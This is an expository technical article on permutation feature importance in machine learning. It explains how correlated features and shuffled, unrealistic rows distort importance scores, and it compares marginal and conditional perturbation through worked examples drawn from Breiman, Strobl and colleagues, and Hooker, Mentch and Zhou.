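# Correlated Features and Unrealistic Inputs in Model-Agnostic Feature Importance

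## How permutation importance works and what correlation does to it

Feature importance measures score each input of a predictive model by how much the model's predictions, or their accuracy, depend on it. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use them on models too complicated to read directly, such as neural networks or collections of several hundred decision trees. Some measures work for only one type of model, but model-agnostic measures work for any model because they require only running it on chosen inputs and recording its outputs. To compute permutation importance, a very common model-agnostic measure, researchers shuffle the values of one feature (a column of the data, such as age or income) among the rows, run the model again, and record how much worse the predictions become.

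Permutation importance is easy to explain and takes little computation. But when features depend on one another, shuffling one of them by itself produces combinations of values that never occur, and the score is then based partly on the model's predictions for those combinations. Statisticians have objected to this for nearly two decades, while other researchers defend the practice. They disagree partly about how wrong the scores are and partly about what the scores are supposed to mean.

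### Shuffling one column

Suppose a data set has N rows, and row i holds the feature values xᵢ and the outcome yᵢ. Someone has already trained a model f. A loss L(y, f(x)) measures how bad the prediction f(x) is when the true outcome is y; for numerical outcomes the usual choice is squared loss, (y − f(x))². To score feature j, shuffle column j and leave everything else in place, outcomes included. Call the resulting rows zᵢ. Permutation importance is the increase in average loss:

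importance of feature j = (1/N) Σᵢ [ L(yᵢ, f(zᵢ)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ]

Permutation importance does not retrain the model, so f is the same function in both terms. A feature that f does not use scores exactly zero. If f does use the feature, the shuffled values no longer match the outcomes, and the loss usually rises. A single shuffle gives a noisy estimate, so analysts repeat the shuffle and average the results.

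The statistician Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance for random forests in *Random Forests* (2001). A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on a prediction, each trained on its own random sample of the rows. The rows left out of a tree's sample are its out-of-bag data. Breiman shuffled a feature's values within those rows, had the tree classify them, combined the votes of all the trees and reported the percentage increase in the misclassification rate. In one example, he predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling one particular vote tripled the error, and a forest trained on that vote alone had a test error of 4.3%, about the same as a forest trained on all 16.

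In the diabetes data from the paper that introduced permutation importance, feature 2 scored highest, followed by feature 8 and then feature 6. A forest using only feature 2 misclassified 29.7% of cases, against 23.1% with every feature available. Adding feature 8 reduced the error only to 29.4%, while adding the lower-ranked feature 6 reduced it to 26.4%. Breiman attributed this to feature 8 carrying some of the same information as feature 2. If two features are identical and predictive, a forest splits on each about equally often and shuffling either one increases the error equally, yet the second adds nothing once the first is in the model.

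### Rows that cannot exist

Besides creating redundancy, correlation affects the shuffled rows themselves. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) illustrates this with a model whose features include both sex and pregnancy status. Four invented patients are enough to follow the arithmetic by hand, with the number of clinic visits in a year as the outcome.

| Patient | Sex | Pregnant | Visits | Pregnant after one shuffle | Tree A's new prediction | Tree B's new prediction |
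|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | yes | 10 | no | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | F | no | 2 | no | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | M | no | 1 | **yes** | **10** | **1** |
| 4 | M | no | 1 | no | 1 | 1 |

Tree A splits on pregnancy first. It predicts ten visits for anyone pregnant, two for a woman who isn't pregnant, and one for a man who isn't pregnant. Tree B splits on sex first. It predicts one visit for any man, ten for a pregnant woman, and two for a woman who isn't pregnant. Both trees fit all four patients perfectly and make the same prediction for any real patient. They differ only on pregnant men, and the shuffle has turned patient 3 into a pregnant man.

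The single "yes" is equally likely to land on any of the four rows, so over many shuffles pregnant men appear as often as pregnant women, which is the point of Hooker and colleagues' example. If the "yes" stays with patient 1, the loss stays at zero. If it lands on patient 2, both trees are off by 8 visits for two patients, an average squared loss of 32. If it lands on a man, both trees are off by 8 for patient 1, and Tree A is also off by 9 for the man, so the average loss is 36.25 for Tree A and 16 for Tree B. Averaged over the four cases, the importance of pregnancy is about 26.1 in Tree A and 16 in Tree B, and the whole difference comes from predictions about pregnant men.

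Permutation can create impossible rows in other data sets too. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. The new row is probably more often possible but very unlikely, such as a tall adult with the weight of a ten-year-old.

Like permutation importance, two popular kinds of plot evaluate the model on rows in which one feature's value has been replaced and the others kept. A partial dependence plot sets the feature to the same value in every row and shows how the average prediction changes with that value. An individual conditional expectation plot shows a separate curve for each row.

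### Marginal and conditional perturbation

Shuffling is one way among several to replace a feature's values. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, put the whole family into one formula. Write Xⱼ for the feature of interest, X₋ⱼ for all the other features, Xⱼ′ for the replacement value and E for the average over the population. Then

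importance of feature j = E[ L(Y, f(Xⱼ′, X₋ⱼ)) ] − E[ L(Y, f(X)) ]

and the methods differ in where Xⱼ′ comes from.

*Marginal perturbation*, such as shuffling a column, draws Xⱼ′ from the feature's overall distribution and ignores the rest of the row. *Conditional perturbation* draws Xⱼ′ from the feature's distribution among rows with the same values of the other features. The new value then fits its row, but it adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features already provide. Among the four patients, a man's "no" could only be replaced by another "no", while a woman's value could become "yes" or "no". Unlike shuffling, conditional perturbation requires a model of how the features depend on one another. In *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) built an early version that takes its groupings from the forest itself.

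The *data manifold*, a term used loosely here, is the region of input space where real data occur. An input is off-manifold when its combination of values has almost no probability. *Extrapolation* is a model's prediction at a point with little or no training data nearby. When features are dependent, marginal perturbation moves some rows off the manifold, where the model has to extrapolate. Conditional perturbation keeps every row on the manifold if the analyst knows the conditional distribution exactly.

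An example from Ewald and colleagues shows how much marginal and conditional importance can differ. Let X₁ be a standard normal variable, let X₂ be an exact copy of it, and let the outcome Y be standard normal and independent of both. The model is f(x) = x₁ − x₂. On every real row the copies cancel and the prediction is 0, so the expected squared loss is the variance of Y, which is 1. Shuffling x₁ alone replaces it with an independent copy, X₁′. The loss becomes the variance of Y − X₁′ + X₂, three independent terms with variance 1 each, and rises to 3. Marginal importance is therefore 2, even though X₁ is unrelated to the outcome. Conditional importance is 0, because x₂ determines x₁ and conditional perturbation therefore leaves x₁ unchanged. The marginal result still reflects how the model uses x₁, since changing x₁ by hand while holding x₂ fixed would change the prediction.

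### One model, three scores

A model that predicts well is a better test case than that one. Let Y = X₁ + X₂ plus independent noise, and let the model be exactly right, with f(x) = x₁ + x₂. The two features are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r. The loss is squared, and each row gets one random replacement X₁′ for X₁. X₂ cancels, and the noise adds the same amount to the loss before and after the replacement, so the importance of X₁ is the mean squared difference between its old and new values, E[(X₁ − X₁′)²].

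Under marginal perturbation, X₁′ is independent of X₁ and has the same variance. Variances of independent quantities add, so the importance is 1 + 1 = 2 regardless of r.

Conditional perturbation replaces X₁ with a value drawn from rows that have the same X₂. Among those rows, X₁ has mean rX₂ and variance 1 − r². The old value and the replacement are independent draws from this narrower distribution, so the importance is 2(1 − r²), which is 0.38 at r = 0.9.

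A third approach is to drop X₁ and train a new model on X₂ alone. The best such model predicts (1 + r)X₂, with a larger weight on X₂ because X₂ also predicts part of X₁. The error beyond the noise is X₁ − rX₂, which has variance 1 − r², so mean squared error rises by 0.19 at r = 0.9.

| Correlation r | Marginal | Conditional | Refitting without X₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
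| 0.9 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Refitting gives exactly half the conditional score in every row, for a reason unrelated to correlation. A random replacement increases the loss in two ways. It removes the information in the true X₁, which adds 1 − r², and it introduces random scatter around the mean rX₂, which adds another 1 − r². The refitted model in effect uses the mean, so its loss increases only from the missing information. An analyst could get the same halving without refitting by drawing many conditional replacements for each row and averaging the *predictions* before computing the loss. Averaging the *losses* over many shuffles, as ordinary software does, makes the score more stable but doesn't remove the factor of two.

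Conventions differ in the literature. Hooker and colleagues define the population version of permutation importance with the predictions averaged first, which would make the marginal score here 1, but their theorem about actual shuffling includes the factor of 2. The choice does not affect rankings as long as the same convention applies to all the features, but raw scores from different papers may not be comparable.

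The pattern also holds with more than two features. *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), the first version of the same work, proves that for any linear model fitted by least squares, the expected marginal score is twice the squared coefficient times the feature's variance, whatever the correlations. The conditional score replaces that variance with the part that remains once the other features are known. Borgonovo and colleagues drop the assumption of linearity and show that, under squared loss and for a model that predicts perfectly, conditional importance is twice the variance in the outcome that remains when every feature except Xⱼ is held fixed.

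At r = 0.9, the two features differ by more than 1.4 in about a third of the shuffled rows, but in fewer than two real rows per thousand. These unrealistic rows don't distort the marginal score of 2, because f is correct everywhere, including where there are no data. A model trained on real observations may be wrong where there are no data.

### What the usual software computes

Many Python users will meet permutation importance through the scikit-learn user guide, where the chapter *Permutation feature importance* describes the marginal form, which shuffles one column, scores the model again, and repeats. The library's *permutation_importance* function shuffles each column five times by default and has no setting for conditional replacement. For neural networks in PyTorch, the default is similar. According to Captum's *Feature Permutation* documentation, it treats each number in the input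 as a feature and shuffles it independently. Users can pass a mask that groups features so that they move together. Grouping sex with pregnancy would avoid creating records of pregnant men, but the pair would get one joint score, and its values could still conflict with features outside the group.

The scikit-learn guide warns about correlated features, but not about impossible rows. It says that when one of two correlated features is shuffled, the model can still get much of the same information from the other, so both receive low scores even if they matter. It suggests clustering the correlated features and keeping one from each cluster.

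The guide's warning is consistent with a marginal score of 2 at every correlation, because the warning concerns what training does with redundant features. Suppose the outcome is twice X₁ and the model is f(x) = 2x₁. By the linear formula, shuffling x₁ raises the loss by 2 × 2² = 8. Now add a perfect copy X₂ and let training divide the weight, so that f(x) = x₁ + x₂. Predictions on real rows stay the same, but shuffling either copy now raises the loss by only 2, because each coefficient is half the original. If the coefficients are held fixed, correlation does not change the marginal score.

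### The target and the estimate

Each of the three scores in the table is a *target quantity*, the number a measure would give if we had unlimited data and knew the true relationship. In practice, an analyst estimates that target by computing the score from a fitted model. This raises two questions, and answering one does not answer the other.

One question is whether the target is the right measure of importance. At r = 0.9, the importance of X₁ could be 2, because the outcome moves one for one with X₁ when X₂ is held fixed, or 0.38, because someone who already knows X₂ learns little from X₁. More data cannot settle which value is right. Hooker and colleagues call the issue inescapable and say that the right summary depends on the application.

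The other is whether the fitted model estimates the target well. In the two-feature example, the training data contain almost no rows with a high X₁ and a low X₂, but a random forest's marginal score depends heavily on its predictions for such rows. If those predictions are off, the score differs from 2, and the part of the difference due to the model's errors off the manifold is *extrapolation bias*. Hooker and colleagues consider this bias at least as important as the choice of target. The bias depends on the model. When they fitted linear regressions to data from a linear relationship, permutation importance ranked the features correctly even with two of them correlated at 0.9, because a line that fits the relationship where there are data also fits it elsewhere. A larger sample may help where odd combinations are rare, but not where they are impossible, as with a pregnant man.

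The question also makes sense only if the score is meant to describe the world. For someone auditing a particular model, Tree A's prediction of ten visits for a pregnant man is a fact about Tree A, and a score that reflects it is not mistaken. Strobl and colleagues, writing about genetics and hospital mortality, did want to learn about the world, but they objected mainly to what the score measures. They argued that in most applications people want to know what a feature contributes once the others are known.

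## Strobl and colleagues: shuffling tests the wrong hypothesis

Permutation tests, which shuffle one variable to check whether it is independent of another, are much older than permutation importance. Strobl and colleagues pointed out in 2008 that permutation importance amounts to such a test, and argued that it tests a kind of independence few analysts care about.

Some later writers, including Hooker and Mentch, cite an earlier paper by Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) for the finding that permutation scores favour correlated features. But that paper, *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, simulated all its features independently, so correlation played no part. It compared one continuous feature with four categorical ones that had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. A feature with more categories gives a tree more ways to split, so one of them is more likely to look good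 by chance. Drawing each tree's training rows with replacement adds to this bias. When no feature was related to the outcome, the average permutation score was close to zero for all five, but the 20-category feature's scores varied most, so it could easily rank first in a single run. The paper's remedy was to build the forest with the *cforest* function in the R package *party*, which chooses splits by significance tests and can draw rows without replacement. The 2008 paper uses the same software on a different problem.

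### How a useless feature gets into the trees

The simulation in the 2008 paper has twelve normally distributed features with variance 1. The outcome is a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. The weights are 5, 5, 2 and 0 for X₁ to X₄, then −5, −5, −2 and 0 for X₅ to X₈, and 0 for the last four. X₁ to X₄ are correlated with one another at 0.9, and all the others are independent. The first two groups of four have the same weights apart from sign, so a difference between their scores must come from the correlation.

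A decision tree is built one split at a time, and the first split depends on how well each feature predicts the outcome on its own. X₄ has a coefficient of zero, but it is positively correlated with X₁, X₂ and X₃. In *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010) reused the design and calculated that X₄ has a correlation of 0.78 with the outcome, compared with −0.36 for X₅, which does affect the outcome. Given a choice between the two, a tree will therefore use X₄ for its first split.

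How often this happens depends on mtry, the number of randomly drawn features considered at each split. With mtry at 1, Strobl and colleagues found that trees split first on X₃ or X₄ as often as on X₁ or X₂. With a larger mtry, trees split first on X₃ and X₄ less often than on X₁ and X₂, but still more often than on X₅ and X₆. Most of this advantage disappears further down the tree, because a branch that has already split on X₁ gains little from X₄. Nicodemus and colleagues also set every coefficient to zero while keeping the correlations. Correlated features then lost their advantage at the first split, and the trees chose the uncorrelated ones slightly more often.

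### Two null hypotheses

Suppose the outcome is unrelated to every feature. Shuffling the outcomes then leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so any statistic computed before and after the shuffle should differ only by chance. A large difference is evidence against independence. In permutation importance, the statistic is the model's accuracy on out-of-bag rows, and the null hypothesis is whatever must be true for the shuffle to leave the distribution unchanged.

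Write Z for all the features other than Xⱼ, and ⊥ for "is independent of". Shuffling Xⱼ breaks its tie to the outcome Y and its ties to Z at the same time, so the hypothesis behind the ordinary shuffle is

marginal null: Xⱼ ⊥ (Y, Z), or P(Y, Xⱼ, Z) = P(Y, Z) · P(Xⱼ)

Strobl and colleagues wanted to test something narrower, namely whether Xⱼ helps to predict Y once the other features are known:

conditional null: Xⱼ ⊥ Y given Z, or P(Y | Xⱼ, Z) = P(Y | Z)

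The marginal null is the conditional null plus the requirement that Xⱼ be independent of Z. A positive score could therefore mean that Xⱼ carries information of its own about the outcome, or only that it is related to the other features. The paper instead divides the marginal null into Xⱼ ⊥ Y and Xⱼ ⊥ Z, and wrongly calls this equivalent. If Xⱼ and Z are two fair coin tosses and Y records whether they differ, Xⱼ is independent of Y and of Z, yet shuffling it reduces a perfect model to guessing. The correct division suits the paper's argument better because it isolates the requirement the paper objects to, that Xⱼ be independent of Z.

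Their motivating example comes from hospital statistics. Hospitals that treat sicker patients have both more complications after surgery and higher mortality, so the association between the two doesn't show that complications cause the deaths. Among patients who are equally ill, the association disappears. The null hypothesis that complication rates and mortality are independent is therefore false marginally but true conditional on how ill the patients are.

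### Correlation alone is not enough

A feature that the model ignores always scores zero, even when the null hypothesis is false. Strobl and colleagues note this for single trees. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, proved a more general result for outcomes that are a sum of separate functions of each feature, plus noise. If the model is the true function, the permutation importance of Xⱼ is twice the variance of its own term, however the features are correlated. X₄ has no term, so it would score zero even though its correlation of 0.9 with three other features makes the marginal null badly false.

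The same holds beyond sums. If Xⱼ adds nothing once Z is known, the best possible prediction doesn't use Xⱼ, and both kinds of shuffling give it an importance of zero, at least where the data cover every combination of values. For a feature like X₄, the two hypotheses give different scores only when the fitted model uses it anyway. So the objection to the shuffle depends on how trees pick their splits.

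A small calculation shows how the two combine. Let the outcome equal X₁ exactly, let X₄ be correlated with X₁ at 0.9, and let half the trees in a forest rely on X₁ and half on X₄, so that roughly f(x) = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₄. The mean squared error is 0.05. Shuffling x₄ raises it to 0.50, and shuffling x₁ raises it to 0.60. The marginal scores are therefore 0.45 for X₄, which adds nothing once X₁ is known, and 0.55 for X₁, which determines the outcome. Replacing each x₄ with a draw from rows with the same x₁ leaves the error at 0.05, so the conditional score of X₄ is zero, while that of X₁ is 0.19. Conditional perturbation thus corrects for the model's use of X₄ as a stand-in for X₁, although the model still uses it.

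### Shuffling within a grid

To test the conditional null, one would shuffle Xⱼ only among rows with identical values of Z. With continuous features no two rows match, so Strobl and colleagues group similar rows instead, and use the forest to determine which rows are similar. They score Xⱼ as follows.

1. Choose the features to condition on. In the simulation these were all features with a correlation of at least 0.2 with Xⱼ.
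2. Take one tree and measure its accuracy on its out-of-bag rows.
3. Collect every cutpoint at which that tree splits one of the conditioning features. Extend each cut across the whole input space, even if the tree used it on only one branch. The cuts form a grid.
4. Shuffle Xⱼ among the out-of-bag rows within each cell of the grid, and measure the accuracy again.
5. Record the drop in accuracy, and average the drops over all the trees.

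The grid takes no extra computation to learn, handles both categorical and continuous features, and differs from tree to tree. It is also coarse. In the earlier example, where f(x) = x₁ + x₂ and the correlation is 0.9, the marginal score of X₁ is 2 and the fully conditional score is 0.38. If the tree cuts X₂ only once, at its median, shuffling within the two halves gives X₁ a score of 0.97. Cutting at the three quartiles lowers the score to 0.61.

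Finer grids can leave too few rows in each cell to shuffle, because the number of cells multiplies with each conditioning feature. Five cuts on each of three features make 216 cells, but a tree trained on 63% of 500 rows has only about 185 out-of-bag rows to divide among them. A row alone in its cell has no other row to swap values with. Strobl and colleagues thought that strict conditioning did no harm in theory and that the limited depth of the trees would keep the grids manageable. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) raises the opposite concern: with many conditioning features, cells large enough to hold several rows may be so large that shuffling within them still produces unrealistic combinations. Other methods, such as those in the R package that *xplainfi* (2026) describes, draw new values from an estimated conditional distribution instead.

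### The simulation against the theory

Strobl and colleagues ran the twelve-feature simulation 500 times. With the ordinary shuffle, the correlated features scored far too high relative to their coefficients, especially when mtry was small. With the grid, X₁ and X₂ scored almost the same as X₅ and X₆. The scores of X₃ and X₄ also fell, but stayed above those of their uncorrelated counterparts, X₇ and X₈. The grid scores also varied less between runs. Strobl and colleagues considered the grid a success because its scores reflected the coefficients much better.

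The linear-model formulas of Hooker and Mentch give both target quantities. Every feature here has variance 1, so the marginal target is twice the squared coefficient. The conditional target is the marginal target multiplied by the variance that remains in the feature once the other features are known. For X₁, which has three features correlated with it and with each other at 0.9, the remaining variance is 1 − 3(0.81)/2.8, or about 0.13.

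| Feature | Coefficient | Correlation with outcome | Marginal target | Conditional target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂ | 5 | 0.82 | 50 | 6.6 |
| X₃ | 2 | 0.80 | 8 | 1.1 |
| X₄ | 0 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| X₅, X₆ | −5 | −0.36 | 50 | 50 |
| X₇ | −2 | −0.15 | 8 | 8 |
| X₈ to X₁₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A measure that tested the conditional null would give X₁ about 13% of the importance of X₅, but in the simulation they were almost equal. The comparison is rough because a forest isn't a linear model, but the most likely explanation is that the grid provides only partial conditioning, which happened to remove about as much importance as the forest had added.

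The pattern the paper treats as correct, with X₁ and X₅ equally important, is the *marginal* target. An analyst who knew the true function and shuffled columns in the ordinary way would get exactly that pattern. The coefficients are therefore an odd standard for judging a conditional measure, since a better version of the method would match them less well. It also follows that ordinary shuffling gives X₁ more importance than X₅ because of the fitted forest, not the choice of null hypothesis. Hooker and colleagues later attributed much of this difference to extrapolation.

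Two repetitions of the experiment support this reading. Nicodemus and colleagues grew larger trees and found that, with mtry at 3 or 8, the conditional scores of X₅ and X₆ rose above those of X₁ and X₂. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, found that X₁ and X₂ scored higher than X₅ and X₆ with 200 rows but lower with 1,000. They did not determine why. Larger samples and larger trees both produce more cutpoints, and the resulting finer grid should move the scores towards those in the conditional column of the table.

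### A change of ranks in real data

Strobl and colleagues also scored 104 features of 310 short protein sequences (peptides), where the outcome is whether the sequence binds to a target. The features are 13 chemical properties, such as volume, charge and polarity, at each of eight positions. The highest-scoring features stood out under both methods. Below them, the order depended on the shuffle:

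| Feature | Rank, ordinary shuffle | Rank, shuffle within grid |
|---|---|---|
| h2y8 | 8 | 9 |
| flex8 | 9 | 8 |
| pol3 | 11 | 7 |

They explain the reversal by what each feature is correlated with. h2y8 and flex8 are correlated with influential features (h2y8 in particular with pol8, the polarity at position eight), while pol3, the polarity at position three, is correlated only with features that matter little. Conditioning therefore lowered the scores of h2y8 and flex8 and left pol3's score nearly unchanged.

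The paper concludes that pol3 "is really more important", but the data can't establish this because nobody knows the true ranking. The example shows that the choice of shuffle can affect which features are shortlisted. Someone who kept the top eight would have included h2y8 after the ordinary shuffle and pol3 after the conditional one. But the shifts are small for a list of 104 features, and flex8, which conditioning was supposed to demote, moved up a place.

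### Whether to call it a bias

Nicodemus and colleagues, including Strobl, tried to reconcile her results with an earlier study by Nicodemus and Malley that had found no such bias. They simulated 500 data sets of 2,000 rows, with and without a real effect. When the features affected the outcome, the ordinary shuffle again gave correlated features a larger share of the importance. In the abstract, they describe the ordinary scores as "unbiased" for the case where every coefficient was zero.

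Debeer and Strobl cite the same paper for what looks like the opposite result. They write that highly correlated features have positive importance even when no feature is related to the outcome, to support their claim that the ordinary shuffle picks up dependence between features. The body of the 2010 paper reports that correlated features did score higher in the null simulation, by about 0.014, which Nicodemus and colleagues describe as negligible. The outcome in that simulation was pure noise with a variance of 0.5 (or 0.25, if the 0.5 they report is a standard deviation), so the excess was roughly 3% to 6% of the variance. In the *party* forests, the kind used in the 2008 paper, the excess was below 0.0005. Debeer and Strobl are right that the effect is positive, but it is small enough to support the abstract. A correlation of 0.9 between features produced almost no importance by itself,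 as one would expect if a feature gains importance only when the model uses it.

The small excess can still mislead when software divides each score by its standard error, as the R package *randomForest* does by default, according to the 2007 paper by Strobl and colleagues. Nicodemus and colleagues found that this scaled score was clearly biased towards correlated features under the null, and that none of the other measures had a substantial bias in that case.

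Nicodemus and colleagues doubted that "bias" was the right word when the data contain real effects. The scores don't match the coefficients of the equation that generated the data, but a forest isn't meant to recover those coefficients. Whether the extra importance given to correlated features is a fault depends on the use. In a genome-wide study, genetic markers are correlated mostly because they lie close together on a chromosome, so high scores for several neighbours of a causal variant help researchers find the region. In a small study that aims to separate real influences from spurious ones, the extra importance is a nuisance, and the conditional score may be preferable. Conditional scores are also slow to compute. Nicodemus and colleagues could compute them for only 500 of their 2,000 rows, and Gregorutti and colleagues considered the method impractical for several hundred features.

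*Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) makes the opposite complaint, also found in the scikit-learn guide, that correlated features mask one another and score too low. Both complaints can be true because they hold different things fixed. Strobl and colleagues compare features with equal coefficients. Gregorutti and colleagues fix each feature's correlation with the outcome, at 0.7 for example, and vary the correlation c between two such features. The importance of each is then 2(0.7/(1 + c))², which falls from 0.98 at c = 0 to 0.27 at c = 0.9, because each feature's coefficient shrinks as the two overlap more. Scores from actual forests, averaged over 100 simulations, followed the same curve. In the twelve-feature design, X₁ and X₅ should tie if judged by their coefficients, but X₁ should be far ahead if they are judged by their correlation with the outcome.

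By 2014 several of the original critics had softened their position. In a letter to a bioinformatics journal, *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases in the literature*, Boulesteix, Janitza and colleagues (2014) wrote that giving a high score to a feature with no effect of its own is "not outright wrong", because there are different concepts of importance, though someone used to regression coefficients would not expect it. In their example, hospitals with clean floors assess fetal health correctly more often, because good hospitals have both clean floors and trained staff. Anyone who knows how well trained the staff are learns nothing more from the floors. Strobl, who co-signed the letter, and her co-authors also conceded that the name "conditional variable importance" was potentially misleading. Readers had confused it with interactions between features and with the "conditional inference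 trees" that *party* grows.

### A range from marginal to partial importance

Debeer and Strobl gave up the idea of a correct hypothesis and instead describe a range with two extremes. *Marginal importance* is how well a feature predicts the outcome when nothing else is known. In linear regression, it is the squared correlation between the feature and the outcome. *Partial importance* is how much the feature improves the prediction when all the other features are already known. In linear regression, it is the squared semi-partial correlation, which equals the loss in explained variance when the feature is dropped.

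They illustrate the extremes with a company that has developed two screening tests, A and B, for a disease. A clinic that can afford only one test should choose the one more strongly associated with the disease, regardless of how much the two overlap. A clinic that already uses an established test X and wants to add A or B should choose the one that contributes more on top of X. A test that nearly duplicates X may add too little to justify buying it, even if it could be the right choice for a clinic using only one test.

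The conditional method has a threshold, s, which Debeer and Strobl treat as a way to control how many features it conditions on. The software tests whether Xⱼ is associated with each other feature and conditions on those for which 1 minus the p-value exceeds s. At s = 1 it conditions on none of them, which gives ordinary permutation importance, and at s = 0 it conditions on all of them. The default in *party* was 0.2, which gives even an unrelated feature an 80% chance of being included. Debeer and Strobl came to regard this as too liberal, and their own package, *permimp*, uses 0.95.

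*permimp* also selects the conditioning features separately for each tree, after dividing every feature at that tree's own cutpoints. This makes the results more stable and allows the test to detect curved relationships. In one simulation, X₂ is the square of X₁ plus a little noise, and the outcome depends on X₁ and its square. Ordinary shuffling gives X₂ a higher score than X₁, although X₂ does not appear in the equation. In *permimp* the score of X₂ drops sharply as soon as s falls below 1. In *party* it declines only gradually, because the test there is for linear association and misses the U-shape. On the peptide data, *permimp* was more than ten times faster.

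P-values shrink as samples grow, so the same threshold s leads to conditioning on more features in a larger data set. With 1,000 rows and s at 0.995, *party* conditions on any feature whose correlation with Xⱼ exceeds 0.089. In one simulation with 1,000 rows and s = 0, the strictest setting, most cells of the grid held a single out-of-bag row, and the scores became small and random, contrary to the 2008 view that strict conditioning is harmless. Debeer and Strobl advise computing the scores at several thresholds, including 1, but none below 0.8, because below that the scores shrink without changing their pattern. They also argue that a forest's importance scores describe that forest's predictions, not the process that generated the data. The 2008 paper had promised the "true impact" of each feature.

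Their range from marginal to partial importance fits full conditioning better than it fits shuffling. At the partial end, the squared semi-partial correlations of the twelve features are exactly proportional to the conditional targets in the table. At the marginal end, the squared correlations with the outcome don't match the shuffling scores. They are 0.62 for X₄ and 0.13 for X₅, but a correct model with shuffled columns gives these features 0 and 50. Despite their similar names, marginal perturbation and marginal importance can therefore rank features in opposite orders for a correct model. Ordinary permutation scores move towards marginal importance only when the trees use stand-ins, and how far they move depends on training. Nicodemus and colleagues found that, with one candidate feature per split, the scores lay between those of one-feature regressions and a full regression, and that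 they moved closer to the true coefficients as the number of candidates (mtry) increased.

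## Hooker, Mentch and Zhou: shuffling forces the model to extrapolate

Strobl and colleagues attributed the odd importance scores of correlated features to the hypothesis behind the shuffle, although their own simulation suggested that the fitted forest caused much of the problem. Giles Hooker and Lucas Mentch focused on the fitted model. Their 2019 preprint, *Please Stop Permuting Features*, groups permutation importance, partial dependence plots and individual conditional expectation plots under the name "permute-and-predict", because all of them change a column and reuse a trained model. Earlier writers had noticed the odd scores, but Hooker and Mentch believed they were the first to explicitly attribute them to extrapolation.

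A peer-reviewed version, with Siyu Zhou as third author, came out in October 2021. Hooker and colleagues added theory and a section on hypothesis tests, and replaced the plea in the title with the claim that variable importance "requires at least one more model". Permutation importance takes little compute because it needs only the model the analyst already has. To avoid extrapolation, the analyst must fit another model that predicts either the outcome without the information in Xⱼ, or Xⱼ itself from the other features.

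Hooker and colleagues accept that an importance score can have more than one reasonable target. Their main criticism is that flexible models produce scores that are wrong whichever target the analyst intended.

### Why a linear model escapes

The proof of their formula for linear models shows why correlation alone does not cause the problem. Let f(x) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₚxₚ be a linear model fitted by least squares, and let eᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ) be its error in row i. The shuffle puts a new value xᵢⱼ′ in place of xᵢⱼ, which lowers the prediction by

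dᵢ = bⱼ(xᵢⱼ − xᵢⱼ′)

The new error is therefore eᵢ + dᵢ, and the squared loss in that row rises by

(eᵢ + dᵢ)² − eᵢ² = dᵢ² + 2eᵢdᵢ

Summed over the rows and averaged over all possible shuffles, the term 2eᵢdᵢ vanishes. Least squares makes the errors sum to zero and leaves them uncorrelated with every feature, so Σ eᵢxᵢⱼ = 0. The new value xᵢⱼ′ equals the column mean x̄ⱼ on average, whatever the row, so its part of the sum is x̄ⱼ Σ eᵢ, which is also zero. Only dᵢ² remains. The old and new values have the same variance and, on average over shuffles, no correlation, so their mean squared difference is twice the variance:

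expected importance of feature j = 2bⱼ² · (1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ)²

Nothing in this formula involves two features at once.

The theorem is about the *fitted* coefficients, which correlation makes less certain. When two features have correlation r, the standard error of each coefficient is 1/√(1 − r²) times as large as it would be without the correlation, or 2.3 times as large when r = 0.9, so the scores will be noisy in a small sample. The theorem's formula also holds when the true relationship is curved, but then the fitted line, and therefore the score, may be wrong away from the data.

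Independent features also protect against distortion, because a shuffled row then has the same distribution as a real one, and even a very flexible model has been trained on rows like it. Large distortions therefore require both dependent features and a learner whose predictions away from the data are unreliable. Apley (2016) had already made the same distinction for partial dependence plots in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*. He wrote that a simple model of the correct form might extrapolate reliably, but that nobody can expect this of a regression tree.

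### Ten features and three kinds of model

To show the effect, Hooker and colleagues simulated data in which the right answer is known:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄ + X₅ + 0·X₆ + 0.5X₇ + 0.8X₈ + 1.2X₉ + 1.5X₁₀ + a little noise

Every feature is uniform between 0 and 1, and all are independent except X₁ and X₂. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou generated that pair with a Gaussian copula, by drawing two normal variables with a correlation of 0 or 0.9 and converting each into its percentile. A correlation of 0.9 makes the two features dependent without changing the distribution of either. For each correlation, they generated 2,000 observations, fitted a random forest, a linear regression and a neural network with 20 hidden nodes, ranked the features by permutation importance, and averaged the ranks over 50 runs.

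With independent features, all three models ranked the features by the size of their coefficients. At a correlation of 0.9, the linear regression still did so, but the random forest and the neural network ranked X₁ and X₂ above X₃, X₄ and X₅, which have the same coefficient.

Neither target quantity justifies this. The table gives the ranks that a perfectly correct model would produce at a correlation of 0.9, with 1 for the least important feature and ties averaged. The last column gives the share of the outcome's variance that each feature predicts alone.

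| Feature | Coefficient | Rank, marginal target | Rank, conditional target | Variance predicted alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂ | 1 | 6 | 2.5 | 31% |
| X₃, X₄, X₅ | 1 | 6 | 7 | 9% |
| X₆ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
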